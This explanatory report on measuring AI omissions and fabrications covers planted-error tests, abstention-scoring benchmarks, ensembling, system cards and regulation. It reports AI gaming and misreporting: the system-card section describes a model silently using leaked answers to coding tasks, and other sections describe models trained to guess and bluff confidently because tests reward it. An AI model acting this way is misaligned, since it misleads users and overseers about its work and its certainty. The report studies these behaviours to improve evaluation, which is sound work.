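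There is no simple rule for extracting facts from a transcript either, but the transcript is in the model's prompt. In a blind check, Fox and colleagues found that their extraction step recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down for the same consultations. This count excludes three of the 30 lists, which had failed an earlier quality check. Listing every synonym of a word is much harder, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

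Chen and colleagues used that harder task to test AI reviewers with planted errors. They gave models answer keys listing the words that could express a given meaning. Some keys were complete, some had two wrong words added, and some had two correct words removed. The models had to name entries to remove or add.

- The 7-billion-parameter model found 71% of the planted extras and 10% of the omissions, a ratio of about seven to one.
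- The 14-billion-parameter model found 86% and 15%, a ratio of about six to one.
- The 72-billion-parameter model found 86% and 38%, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for each complete key.

The largest model's better result on omissions therefore came partly from guessing more. GPT-5.1, run without the medical setting or any disputed synonyms, behaved similarly. On keys for the 15-word task, it found 94% of the extras and 64% of the omissions, but it also proposed removing something from 64% of the correct keys and adding something to 54%. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 points for extras and 9 for omissions, and the 9-point difference is compatible with zero.

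Subtracting the false alarms is a harsh correction, because proposing any word for a complete key is easier than naming the particular word missing from an incomplete one. On the synonym task, it gives GPT-5.1 a score of minus 27 points for omissions, although the model named 57% of the missing words. But the model's additions can't serve as a warning that a key is incomplete, because it also suggested additions for 84% of the complete synonym keys.

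Errors in an answer key can also affect models trained with it. Chen and colleagues used an AI-written key to reward a model during training on a number task. The model ended up 1.9 points less accurate than one trained with a complete key, even though the AI-written key had a recall of 93%.

### AI peer review and pooled findings

Reviewers of scientific papers also have to notice what is missing, usually without seeing the data or the study's original plan. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI models and two commercial review tools check the papers. The first set of errors was too easy to find, and making it harder required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. One deletion removed the explanation of how a study calculated its main measure.

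| System | Errors caught | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| Refine.ink (commercial) | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial) | 30 | 125 | subscription |
| All eleven listed systems | 93 | 3,641 | not given |

Pooling the systems' findings raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93, and the general-purpose models caught 91 without the commercial tools. Running one model three times added nothing, so the gain came from differences between systems. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues merged ten lists from the same model, the combined list still contained at most 55% of the correct entries.

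The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures and exclusions. A reader could no longer tell whether the researchers had tried many analyses and published the one that worked, but no system flagged the omission. If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, the chance of even one error being missed by all of them would have been under 2%. Pooling works well when one model misses an error that others catch, but it can't fix a weakness that all the models share.

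Pooling systems also multiplies the comments that somebody has to read. Going from the best system to all eleven adds 22 planted errors and about 3,100 comments, or roughly 140 comments per extra error. Many are duplicates, and a few well-chosen systems provide most of the gain, so a sensible pool would require much less reading. But Litvak didn't measure false positives. The original papers had flaws of their own, so a comment that matches no planted error may be wrong or may identify a real flaw.

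The totals were also only partly checked. An AI model matched the comments to the planted errors, and Litvak spot-checked the results but didn't verify all 100 errors by hand. The paper doesn't report how many errors were deletions, so it gives no separate catch rate for omissions. The best result is at least plausible, because in a similar test that Litvak cites, across eight subject areas, the best system found 71.6% of the errors.

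Measuring precision requires experts to judge each comment. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, mattered, and was backed by enough evidence from the reviewer.

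GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a composite of the three standards, while the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were not statistically different from that reviewer's. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. Most of the AI reviewers' mistakes came from not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of long papers and supplementary files, or exaggerating minor problems.

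We can't use these ratings to fill in the precision missing from Litvak's test, because Kim and colleagues limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms per paper. In the psychology test, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning made about 51 comments per paper. A reviewer with a limit of five can leave out its less certain criticisms, so its precision would probably fall if it had to list every possible problem it found. The comparison with human reviewers is also somewhat unfair, because they had no such limit and averaged nearly nine criticisms each.

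About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised problems that no human reviewer had mentioned, so an AI reviewer can add something to a human panel. A second AI reviewer would probably add less, because two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two humans.

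## Question-answering tests that separate wrong answers from missing ones

Tests of factual knowledge, like planted errors, let a tester count omissions because the tester knows what should be there. Each question has one expected answer, so the tester can see whether a model gave that answer, gave a wrong one, or declined to answer, which researchers call *abstention*. An abstention is an omission, and a wrong answer is an alteration. Many tests report only accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, which scores both errors as zero.

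### Two models that each get 60 right

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. The bold model answers everything, while the cautious one stays silent when it is unsure.

| | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | 40 | 5 |
| No answer | 0 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Share of given answers that are correct | 60% | 92% |

Accuracy doesn't reflect how differently the two models affect users. Anyone who relies on the bold model's answers will be misled two times in five. With the cautious model, this happens about one time in 13, but the user has to look up 35 answers elsewhere.

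It also gives the cautious model's developer a reason to make the model guess. If the model guessed on the 35 questions it had skipped and got one in seven right, it would have 65 correct answers and 35 wrong ones. Its accuracy would rise by five percentage points, past the bold model's, but it would give seven times as many wrong answers as before.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this incentive is a main reason models still make things up. Their argument has two parts, one for each stage of training.

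In the first stage of training, *pretraining*, a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. Some facts follow no pattern, such as birthdays, so a model that has seen too little about a person can only produce a plausible date. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on such errors by using a language model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice this classifier's error rate. For facts without a pattern, they expect a pretrained model to hallucinate at least as often as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

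Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. But developers tune models to do well on tests, and most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who guess in a multiple-choice exam because a blank earns no marks. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

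"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that adding more hallucination tests wouldn't solve the problem, because a few such tests can't outweigh the many well-known ones that reward guessing. It recommends changing how the well-known tests are scored.

### A penalty that sets a confidence threshold

A speaker from the team describes a simple version of the new scoring in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses points according to how confident the tester wants the model to be before it answers.

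Let t be that confidence, and set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to

p > t

This is the inclusion rule again, with a missed point as the cost of an omission and the penalty as the cost of a fabrication. With no penalty t is 0, so any guess is worth making. The bold and cautious models, tied on accuracy, now separate quickly:

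| Confidence required | Penalty | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 20 | 55 |
| 75% | 3 | −60 | 45 |
| 90% | 9 | −300 | 15 |

A negative score means that, at that penalty, the user would be better off with a model that never answered.

### Can a model tell when it is guessing?

Threshold scoring can improve a model's behaviour only if the model has some idea of when it is likely to be wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably *calibrated* on multiple-choice and true/false questions. When a calibrated model is 80% confident in its answers, about 80% of them are right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says instead that models systematically overestimate their chance of being correct. Both may be right about different models or stages of training. The speaker in the talk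 describes pretrained models as calibrated and blames later training for the guessing.

The scoring depends on whether the model answers, not on any confidence percentage it states. The speaker calls this "behavioral calibration". Suppose the required confidence is 80%, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 4 points, and a model answers because it puts its confidence at 90%. If such answers are right only 70% of the time, the model loses an average of half a point on each. An underconfident model also misses points by not answering questions it would probably have got right. A hospital that wants to show doctors the model's stated confidence still has to test those numbers separately.

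Like tests, the human ratings that developers use to train models reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. AI judges can make this worse. A developer who fixed the tests but kept the ratings would still be teaching the model to bluff, so the remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is probably necessary but not sufficient.

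*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for a general audience, points out that models can abstain. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch between a model's output and the correct one as a hallucination, which presumably includes "I don't know". A model that always says "I don't know" makes no false statements but is useless, so what matters in practice is how many correct answers a model gives up to avoid wrong ones.

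The choice of t is harder to settle because it depends on the user. A pub quiz player should want a guess at 30% confidence, while a pharmacist checking a dose shouldn't want one even at 90%. A leaderboard with a single penalty can therefore suit only one kind of user.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed any that were ambiguous or too easy. The models get no search tools or documents. They are instructed to answer only if they are confident, and are told that abstaining is better than being wrong.

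Another AI model then gives each answer one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place:

- "24.8" is correct.
- "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but not detailed enough.
- "28.0" is incorrect.
- "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

With c, p, i and a for the numbers of answers in these four grades, the main score is

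net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 1, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. A partial answer earns the same as silence. The benchmark also reports a *hallucination rate*, the share of questions without a correct answer on which the model gave a wrong one:

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. Scores have since risen a great deal. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, but the best score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is now 67. The table combines that page with two earlier versions of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* from about spring 2026 and the last one before the revision.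 The share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score.

| | Most accurate model | Its wrong answers | Highest net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5 and Grok 4, 39% | 49% and 39% | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5, 57% | 37% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 |
| Before the October revision | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | 24% | GPT-6 Astra, 44 |
| Late 2026, v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% | 12% | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 |

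In the first three rows, the most accurate model didn't have the best net score. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate in the spring but was wrong on 37% of all questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less accurate but was wrong on at most about 24%.

Memorized questions probably don't explain the high scores. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. When v1.1 came out, the average score of 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the two sets.

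Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on the current leaderboard, at 4%. Fable 5.2 has the top score. It gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, but it has far fewer such questions than most models.

The hallucination rate is a poor guide on its own because a model can lower it just by answering fewer questions. Before the revision, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate of all, 1%. The rate can also rise when a model improves. The cautious model from the earlier example has a rate of 5/40, or 12.5%. If it learned 30 of the answers it had been missing and still got 5 wrong, its rate would rise to 5/10, or 50%.

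This quirk affects a leaderboard that many people use to compare models in general. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy on AA-Omniscience 8% of the weight in its overall Intelligence Index and gave 4% to not hallucinating. Despite the smaller weight on not hallucinating, a model with the results of Claude Fable 5 would raise its index on average by guessing only when it was more than 95% confident, compared with 50% for the net score. Replacing one abstention in every hundred questions with a correct guess would raise the index by less than 0.01 points, because the higher hallucination rate would offset most of the gain from accuracy. A wrong guess would lower the index by about 0.12 points.

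So one prominent index has done part of what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but most of its weight still goes to other tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions where "I don't know" earns no credit.

### SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024 with 4,326 short questions, each with one answer that is easy to check. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced it, reports that GPT-4o and Claude got less than half of them right. Some of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong, and it had too many questions on some subjects. Google's *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions. The answers are mostly dates, people, numbers and places, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, and the models again have no tools.

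The grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is an F1, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly (recall) with the share of attempted questions answered correctly (precision). It simplifies to

F1 = 2 × correct / (attempted + total)

The bold model's F1 is 0.60 and the cautious model's is 0.73, so F1 does separate them. The best score at launch in September 2025 was 55.6 out of 100.

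F1 still rewards a good deal of guessing. An extra answer with probability p of being correct adds an average of 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever p is more than half the current F1. To maximize F1, the cautious model should therefore answer whenever its confidence is above 36%, and a model with a score of 55.6 should answer whenever its confidence is above 28%. This threshold rises with the model's score but never exceeds 50%, regardless of the user's tolerance for errors.

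Neither benchmark predicts how often a model will be wrong in everyday use, because both select hard questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) does the same in its test of 2,104 questions that models answer without tools, keeping only those that were difficult for a group of open models. These tests are better suited to comparing models, though even the comparison may not hold for a particular subject. When AA-Omniscience came out, models from three companies led in its six subject areas.

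### When the penalty changes the ranking

In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5. The new model got 67.2% of the questions right, up from 65.4%, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Fable 5.1 was therefore wrong on 23.8% of all questions and Fable 5 on 22.0%. Different penalties give these scores:

| Confidence required | Penalty | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 |
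|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 67.2 | 65.4 |
| 50% | 1 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| 75% | 3 | −4.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −147 | −133 |

Fable 5.1 is better for a user who doesn't mind wrong answers, while Fable 5 is better for one who needs more than 50% confidence in an answer. The published net score uses the one penalty for wrong answers at which the two models tie. At a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, both score slightly lower than a model that never answers.

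The gap between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon is much wider. Fable 5.2 leads at a penalty of 1, but at a penalty of 9 its 12% of wrong answers subtract 108 points, leaving it with a score of about −29. Gemini 4 Argon, with a hallucination rate of 4%, would beat that if it answered at least 15% of the questions correctly, which it almost certainly does. A firm that needs a model to answer questions about drug doses from memory could sensibly choose one that isn't at the top of the leaderboard.

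These calculations apply different penalties to the same answers. The models were told only that abstaining was better than being wrong, and a model told that the penalty was 9 might abstain more. A fairer test would state the penalty in the instructions and rerun the questions at each penalty. It would also show whether a model can adjust its caution on request, which one set of answers can't show.

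### Precision and recall in long answers

People often want several paragraphs from a model rather than a short answer such as a date. A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* leaves open whether a model that does better on questions with short answers will also do better on those that need long ones.

To score a long answer, a tester usually has a model split it into separate claims and check each against a reliable source. Precision is the share of claims that the source supports. To measure recall, the tester needs a list of the facts a good answer should contain, and counts how many appear. AI systems that check clinical notes use the same method, with a transcript as the source.

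Suppose someone asks for the history of a bridge, and the tester has listed ten expected facts. The answer makes 12 claims, of which nine are true, and six of those nine are on the list. Precision is 9/12, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%.

Recall is harder to define because the other three true claims may be trivia, or they may be facts that the tester should have listed. If the tester adds two of them, the list grows to 12 facts, of which the answer contains eight, and recall becomes 67% even though the answer hasn't changed. Precision stays at 75% because whether a claim is true doesn't depend on what the tester listed. A short question avoids this difficulty by asking for exactly one thing.

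Some testers decide only how many true facts a reader would want, without listing them. The bridge answer's recall is 9/10 if they choose ten and 9/30 if they choose 30. This method takes little work and suits any topic, but a model can score well by adding true facts nobody needs while leaving out that the bridge collapsed.

Abstention is also harder to see in a long answer. A model that is unsure when the bridge opened can simply not mention the date, and the reader may never notice. How much completeness this costs depends on how well the model's confidence separates true claims from false ones. Suppose the model is 95% sure of six of its 12 claims, 70% sure of four and 30% sure of two, and that these figures are accurate:

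| Claims kept | True claims, on average | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 9.1 | 76% |
| The 10 with at least 70% confidence | 8.5 | 85% |
| The 6 with 95% confidence | 5.7 | 95% |

Dropping the two weakest claims raises precision by nine percentage points and loses few true facts. The next cut raises precision by about as much but loses a third of the remaining true facts. If the model's confidence were no better than chance, every cut would remove true and false claims in the same proportion, and precision wouldn't improve.

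Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work on this trade-off by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan. It shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. This rules out a perfect system, but an imperfect one may still have room to reduce both kinds of error.

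The evidence from medical writing is mixed. After Seegmiller and colleagues trained small models, clinicians had less to delete from the models' drafted replies but more to add, though much of the deleted text wasn't false. In contrast, a revised prompt that Asgari and colleagues tried on clinical notes reduced both major fabrications and major omissions. It told the model to write "unknown" where information was missing, which is like answering "I don't know" to a question and shows the reader what to look up.

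## Describing a model's error profile and choosing how to use it

Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have the same net score on AA-Omniscience, but they suit users with different tolerances for wrong answers. To choose between them, a user needs an *error profile*, which gives a system's rates of omission and fabrication on a stated task, by severity, and the method used to count them. The user also needs to know how much harm each error does in their work and how many errors their reviewers catch.

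### What an evaluator should report

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The item counted | Splitting one item into two changes every rate. |
| Fabrication rate and its denominator | "2% of sentences" and "30% of notes" can describe the same set of notes. |
| Omission rate and its denominator | The rate has no meaning until the evaluator says which facts belonged in the output. |
| A confidence interval for each rate | A small test can make a poor system look perfect. |
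| Severity of both kinds of error | A few serious errors can do more harm than many trivial ones. |
| Both rates at several settings | Users can then pick the operating point that suits their costs. |
| The base rate in the test | Precision falls if true cases are rarer in real use than in the test. |
| The counting instrument, with its instructions | A strict reviewer and a lenient one can get very different rates from the same output. |
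| Catch rates with the intended filter in place | Only the errors that survive review do harm. |
| Model version and date | The next version may behave differently. |

The denominators of error rates probably cause the most confusion. Artificial Analysis (2025) leaves correct answers out of the denominator of its hallucination rate, so Fable 5.1 has a rate of 73% even though it answers only 24% of all questions incorrectly.

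Intervals are often too narrow because errors cluster. If a scribe mishears a patient's name, several items in one note may be wrong for the same reason, so ten errors in one consultation are weaker evidence than ten errors spread across ten consultations. In *One note in three*, reviewers verified 10.5% of the candidate errors they examined. The interval is 9.7–11.3% if the candidates are treated as independent, and 8.9–12.1%, about twice as wide, if clustering is taken into account.

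An evaluator who can't decide between a strict and a lenient instrument can publish both results, which gives a buyer more information than either alone. *One note in three* cites a scribe company's study by Bergman and colleagues (2026) that did this. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI-written notes, while clinicians working without its help found them in 6.2%.

To measure catch rates, the evaluator can plant errors in drafts and have the eventual reviewers check the drafts at their usual pace. The evaluator should also count the correct items that reviewers delete.

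It isn't safe to assume that any of these figures will hold on a different task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, even though they included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of general capabilities.

### Running a model twice

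The simplest way to change an error profile is to change the instructions or a threshold. This usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other, though a better prompt sometimes reduces both. Another way is to run the system more than once and keep either every item that appears in any run (the union) or only the items that appear in every run.

Let r be the chance that a run includes a given true and relevant item, and f the chance that it includes a given false one. If the runs are independent, the chance that a true item survives is

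either run: 1 − (1 − r)² = r × (2 − r)

both runs: r × r

For a false item, f replaces r. Taking the union therefore multiplies the number of true items by 2 − r and the number of false items by 2 − f. Because r is larger than f in any useful system, false items grow by the larger factor, so recall rises but precision falls. Requiring agreement multiplies the number of true items by r and the number of false items by the much smaller f, so precision rises but recall falls.

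Real runs are rarely independent, because an item that is hard to find in one run is usually hard to find in the next. If ρ is the correlation between the two runs, the formulas become

either run: r + (1 − ρ) × r × (1 − r)

both runs: r² + ρ × r × (1 − r)

With ρ = 0 these reduce to the earlier formulas. With ρ = 1 the second run adds nothing.

Suppose there are 100 true items to find and 400 false ones that the system might plausibly include, with r = 0.8 and f = 0.05:

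| | True items | False items | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Either run, independent | 96 | 39 | 71% |
| Both runs, independent | 64 | 1 | 98% |
| Either run, ρ = 0.5 | 88 | 29.5 | 75% |
| Both runs, ρ = 0.5 | 72 | 10.5 | 87% |

Correlated errors weaken the agreement rule most. Two independent runs would almost never invent the same thing, so keeping only what both report would remove 19 of the 20 fabrications. At a correlation of 0.5, more than half remain.

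The correlation can be higher than that. Figalová and colleagues' two GPT-5.4 runs each kept about 83% of the eligible studies in the gaze review. Keeping every record that either run kept would have raised recall to 97% if the runs had been independent, but recall rose only to 87%, which implies a correlation of about 0.7. Litvak reran models on papers with planted errors and found no additional errors, whereas three independent runs that each caught 71% would together have caught about 98%. Litvak notes that more varied sampling settings might have helped.

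### Combining different models

Using different models helps more, as it did in Litvak's test. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. The two best models on a leaderboard may therefore be a poor choice for checking each other.

With more than two models, people often take a majority vote. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how the share of correct voters varies from question to question. If N voters are each right with probability p, and the correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of that share is

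p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The average of N independent votes would have a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Measured by this variance, N votes with correlation ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.5, 15 models are equivalent to about 1.9 independent voters, and adding more models never raises this above two.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The comparison is a little unfair to voting because weaker models had an equal vote.

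The paper's conclusion that the 15 models collectively "know" the answer is doubtful. It is based on at least one model being right on 98.4% of the questions, but if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

Choosing diverse models for a majority vote can reduce wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared the majority votes of diverse groups of models with those of other groups of similar ability on ten benchmarks. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten and more correct answers on nine. The gains were small on several benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the diverse groups gave 0.9 more correct answers and 0.9 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions.

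The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers and 1.2 fewer correct answers per hundred questions, and left 5.5 more unanswered. This is an improvement unless losing a correct answer does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as giving a wrong one.

### Adding a validation stage

A validation stage checks the items a system has proposed and rejects those that fail. It can only remove items, so it works best after a step that raises recall. Suppose a validator keeps 95% of true items and 20% of false ones. It would leave about 84 true items and 6 false ones from the union of the two runs with a correlation of 0.5. Recall is then 84% and precision 93%, both higher than for a single run.

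This result depends on the validator's 95%, and the validators in the scribe census may have rejected many real errors. An evaluator should therefore have someone check a random sample of the validator's rejections as well as the items it keeps. A validator built on the same model as the first stage may also make the same mistakes, and so accept many of the false items it was meant to remove.

### One profile in three tasks

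Take the single run from the earlier table, scaled down to 20 true items. The system includes 16 of them, omits 4 and adds 4 fabrications. Suppose it has this same profile on three tasks:

- **Research leads.** A historian wants a list of archives that may hold letters by a minor politician, and will contact each archive before travelling.
- **Medication list.** A clinic wants lists of current medicines for four patients who take five medicines each. A doctor will read the lists before they enter the records.
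- **Public statement.** A city's water company wants to publish 20 facts about a contamination incident. An editor will review the draft.

The amounts of people's time and of harm below are invented. Both are in minutes, with harm to patients and the public measured as the number of minutes people would willingly spend to prevent it.

| | Research leads | Medication list | Public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
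| Cost of a surviving fabrication | 60 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost of a surviving omission | 30 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Checking one item | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Fabrications the reviewer catches | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Omissions the reviewer catches | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Loss from fabrications | 12 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Loss from omissions | 120 | 2,800 | 40 |
| Time spent checking | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| **Total loss** | **232** | **3,220** | **2,080** |
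| Include a doubtful item if its probability is at least | 24% | 13% | 98% |

The historian can use the model with ordinary review. A fabricated archive does little harm because the historian can detect it with an email. The model's list is a better choice than even a manual search that misses nothing if finding 16 good leads by hand would take more than about four hours. A second run would also help. At a correlation of 0.5, keeping every lead that appears in either run would cut the loss from 232 to about 207, because the extra true leads outweigh the extra emails.

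For the medication list, the clinic needs a second search that uses another source. Omissions account for 87% of the loss, and the doctor finds fewer than a third of them in ordinary review. Taking the union of two runs would reduce the total only to about 2,290, and that is optimistic, because no number of runs on a recording can find a medicine that nobody mentioned. If a pharmacist spent 15 minutes per patient comparing the list with pharmacy records and found 90% of the remaining omissions, the total would fall to 760, including the pharmacist's hour.

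The second search also changes which medicines the model should list. With only the doctor's review, the model should include a medicine that has a 13% chance of being current. Once the pharmacist is likely to find anything missing, the threshold for including a medicine rises to about 59%.

The water company needs another workflow because its editor misses one fabrication in ten, which leaves an average of 0.4 false facts in each statement. Requiring two runs to agree would reduce the loss to about 200 if the runs were independent, which might be acceptable. If the correlation between them were 0.5, the loss would be about 1,140, nearly all of it from fabrications that both runs produced.

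Instead, a member of staff could take each fact from a laboratory result or an engineer's log. At 10 minutes per fact, this would take 200 minutes. It would be better than relying on agreement between two correlated runs if it let through fewer than about one false fact per six statements. The model could still compare the finished text with those records and flag unsupported claims, which AI judges do fairly well. The editor could also open a source for every fact in the AI draft, but that would take most of the work of writing the statement from scratch.

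In the example, the model has the same error profile on all three tasks, which is unlikely in practice. A model that reliably extracts medicines from a transcript may do much worse when it has to recall obscure archives.

### What two system cards report

AI developers publish *system cards*, documents that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic and OpenAI published cards two days apart in September 2026 that report very different information about errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model, which differ in their safeguards, and its factual tests used Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a short section on hallucinations.

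| | Anthropic, 1 September | OpenAI, 3 September |
|---|---|---|
| Test of factual errors | Public AA-Omniscience questions | ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for errors |
| Fabrication | Share of questions answered wrongly | Share of responses with any error, and share repeating the flagged error |
| Abstention | Share of questions not answered | Not in the hallucination section |
| Omission | An AI judge's score for leaving out important facts | Not in the hallucination section |

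Anthropic's breakdown into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions is the more useful of the two. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, slightly below its predecessor's, but the difference was within the margin of error. It abstained less often and gave both more correct and more wrong answers, which the net score alone would not show.

Anthropic's information about omissions is harder to use. An AI model probed Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 simulated sessions, and an AI judge scored each one on several dozen measures, including "important omissions", defined as failing to mention facts that the user would clearly find important. The judge scored every session on nearly every measure, whether or not the subject came up, and Anthropic warns that the absolute values are often hard to interpret. The scores can show whether one model omits more than another, but not what share of the relevant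 facts a user would miss. Fox and colleagues' results also give some reason to think the judge missed some omissions.

The same card measures one narrow kind of omission directly. Testers gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks in which the solution was already somewhere in the files, and it used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Anthropic charts this behaviour both as a share of all tasks and as a share of those where the model found the answer. Reporting both is good practice because a model can have a low rate across all tasks simply by failing to find the answer.

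OpenAI's test uses real conversations, so it is closer to everyday use than a quiz is. OpenAI says the error rates are much higher than users should expect, because it chose conversations prone to hallucination. It reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the errors flagged in those conversations came from earlier models. If some of them were Sol's, the test is harder for Sol than for a new model, and part of Astra's advantage may come from how OpenAI chose the conversations.

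The share of responses with any error also depends on how much a model writes. If 1% of a model's claims are false and its errors are independent, a response with 40 claims has a 33% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 claims has an 18% chance. A model could therefore nearly halve the share of its responses with an error by making half as many claims. OpenAI's health tests have the opposite problem, because longer answers can meet more of the grading criteria, so OpenAI subtracts points for length. Reporting an omission rate or the average answer length with the hallucination results would similarly help readers account for how much each model writes.

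OpenAI's later card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists the same single test under hallucinations. Neither company's factual test measures which errors a reviewer would catch. A developer can't know every customer's reviewers, so the customer has to supply that part of the profile.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires *high-risk* systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. These systems include AI in many medical devices and AI used in decisions about jobs, education or credit. Providers must declare a system's accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use, and explain in the technical documentation why those metrics suit the system. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

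The Act doesn't specify which metrics to use or require separate rates for omissions and fabrications. A provider could try to declare a single accuracy figure, though one that hid most of a system's misses would be hard to justify in the technical documentation. A vulnerability scanner or a law firm's drafting tool would normally fall outside the high-risk category. The Act's other rules for general-purpose models don't require developers to publish either error rate.

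Some rules for medical devices are more specific. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers of diagnostic and measuring devices to state the limits of their accuracy. The companion regulation for laboratory tests lists sensitivity, specificity and predictive values among the measures of clinical performance.

The US rule for software that marks suspicious areas on medical images comes closest to requiring a full error profile. The manufacturer must test the software together with the people who read the images and filter its output, and show that it improves their performance on measures such as sensitivity, specificity and predictive value. The test must include enough cases from important groups of patients to give confidence intervals for each group.

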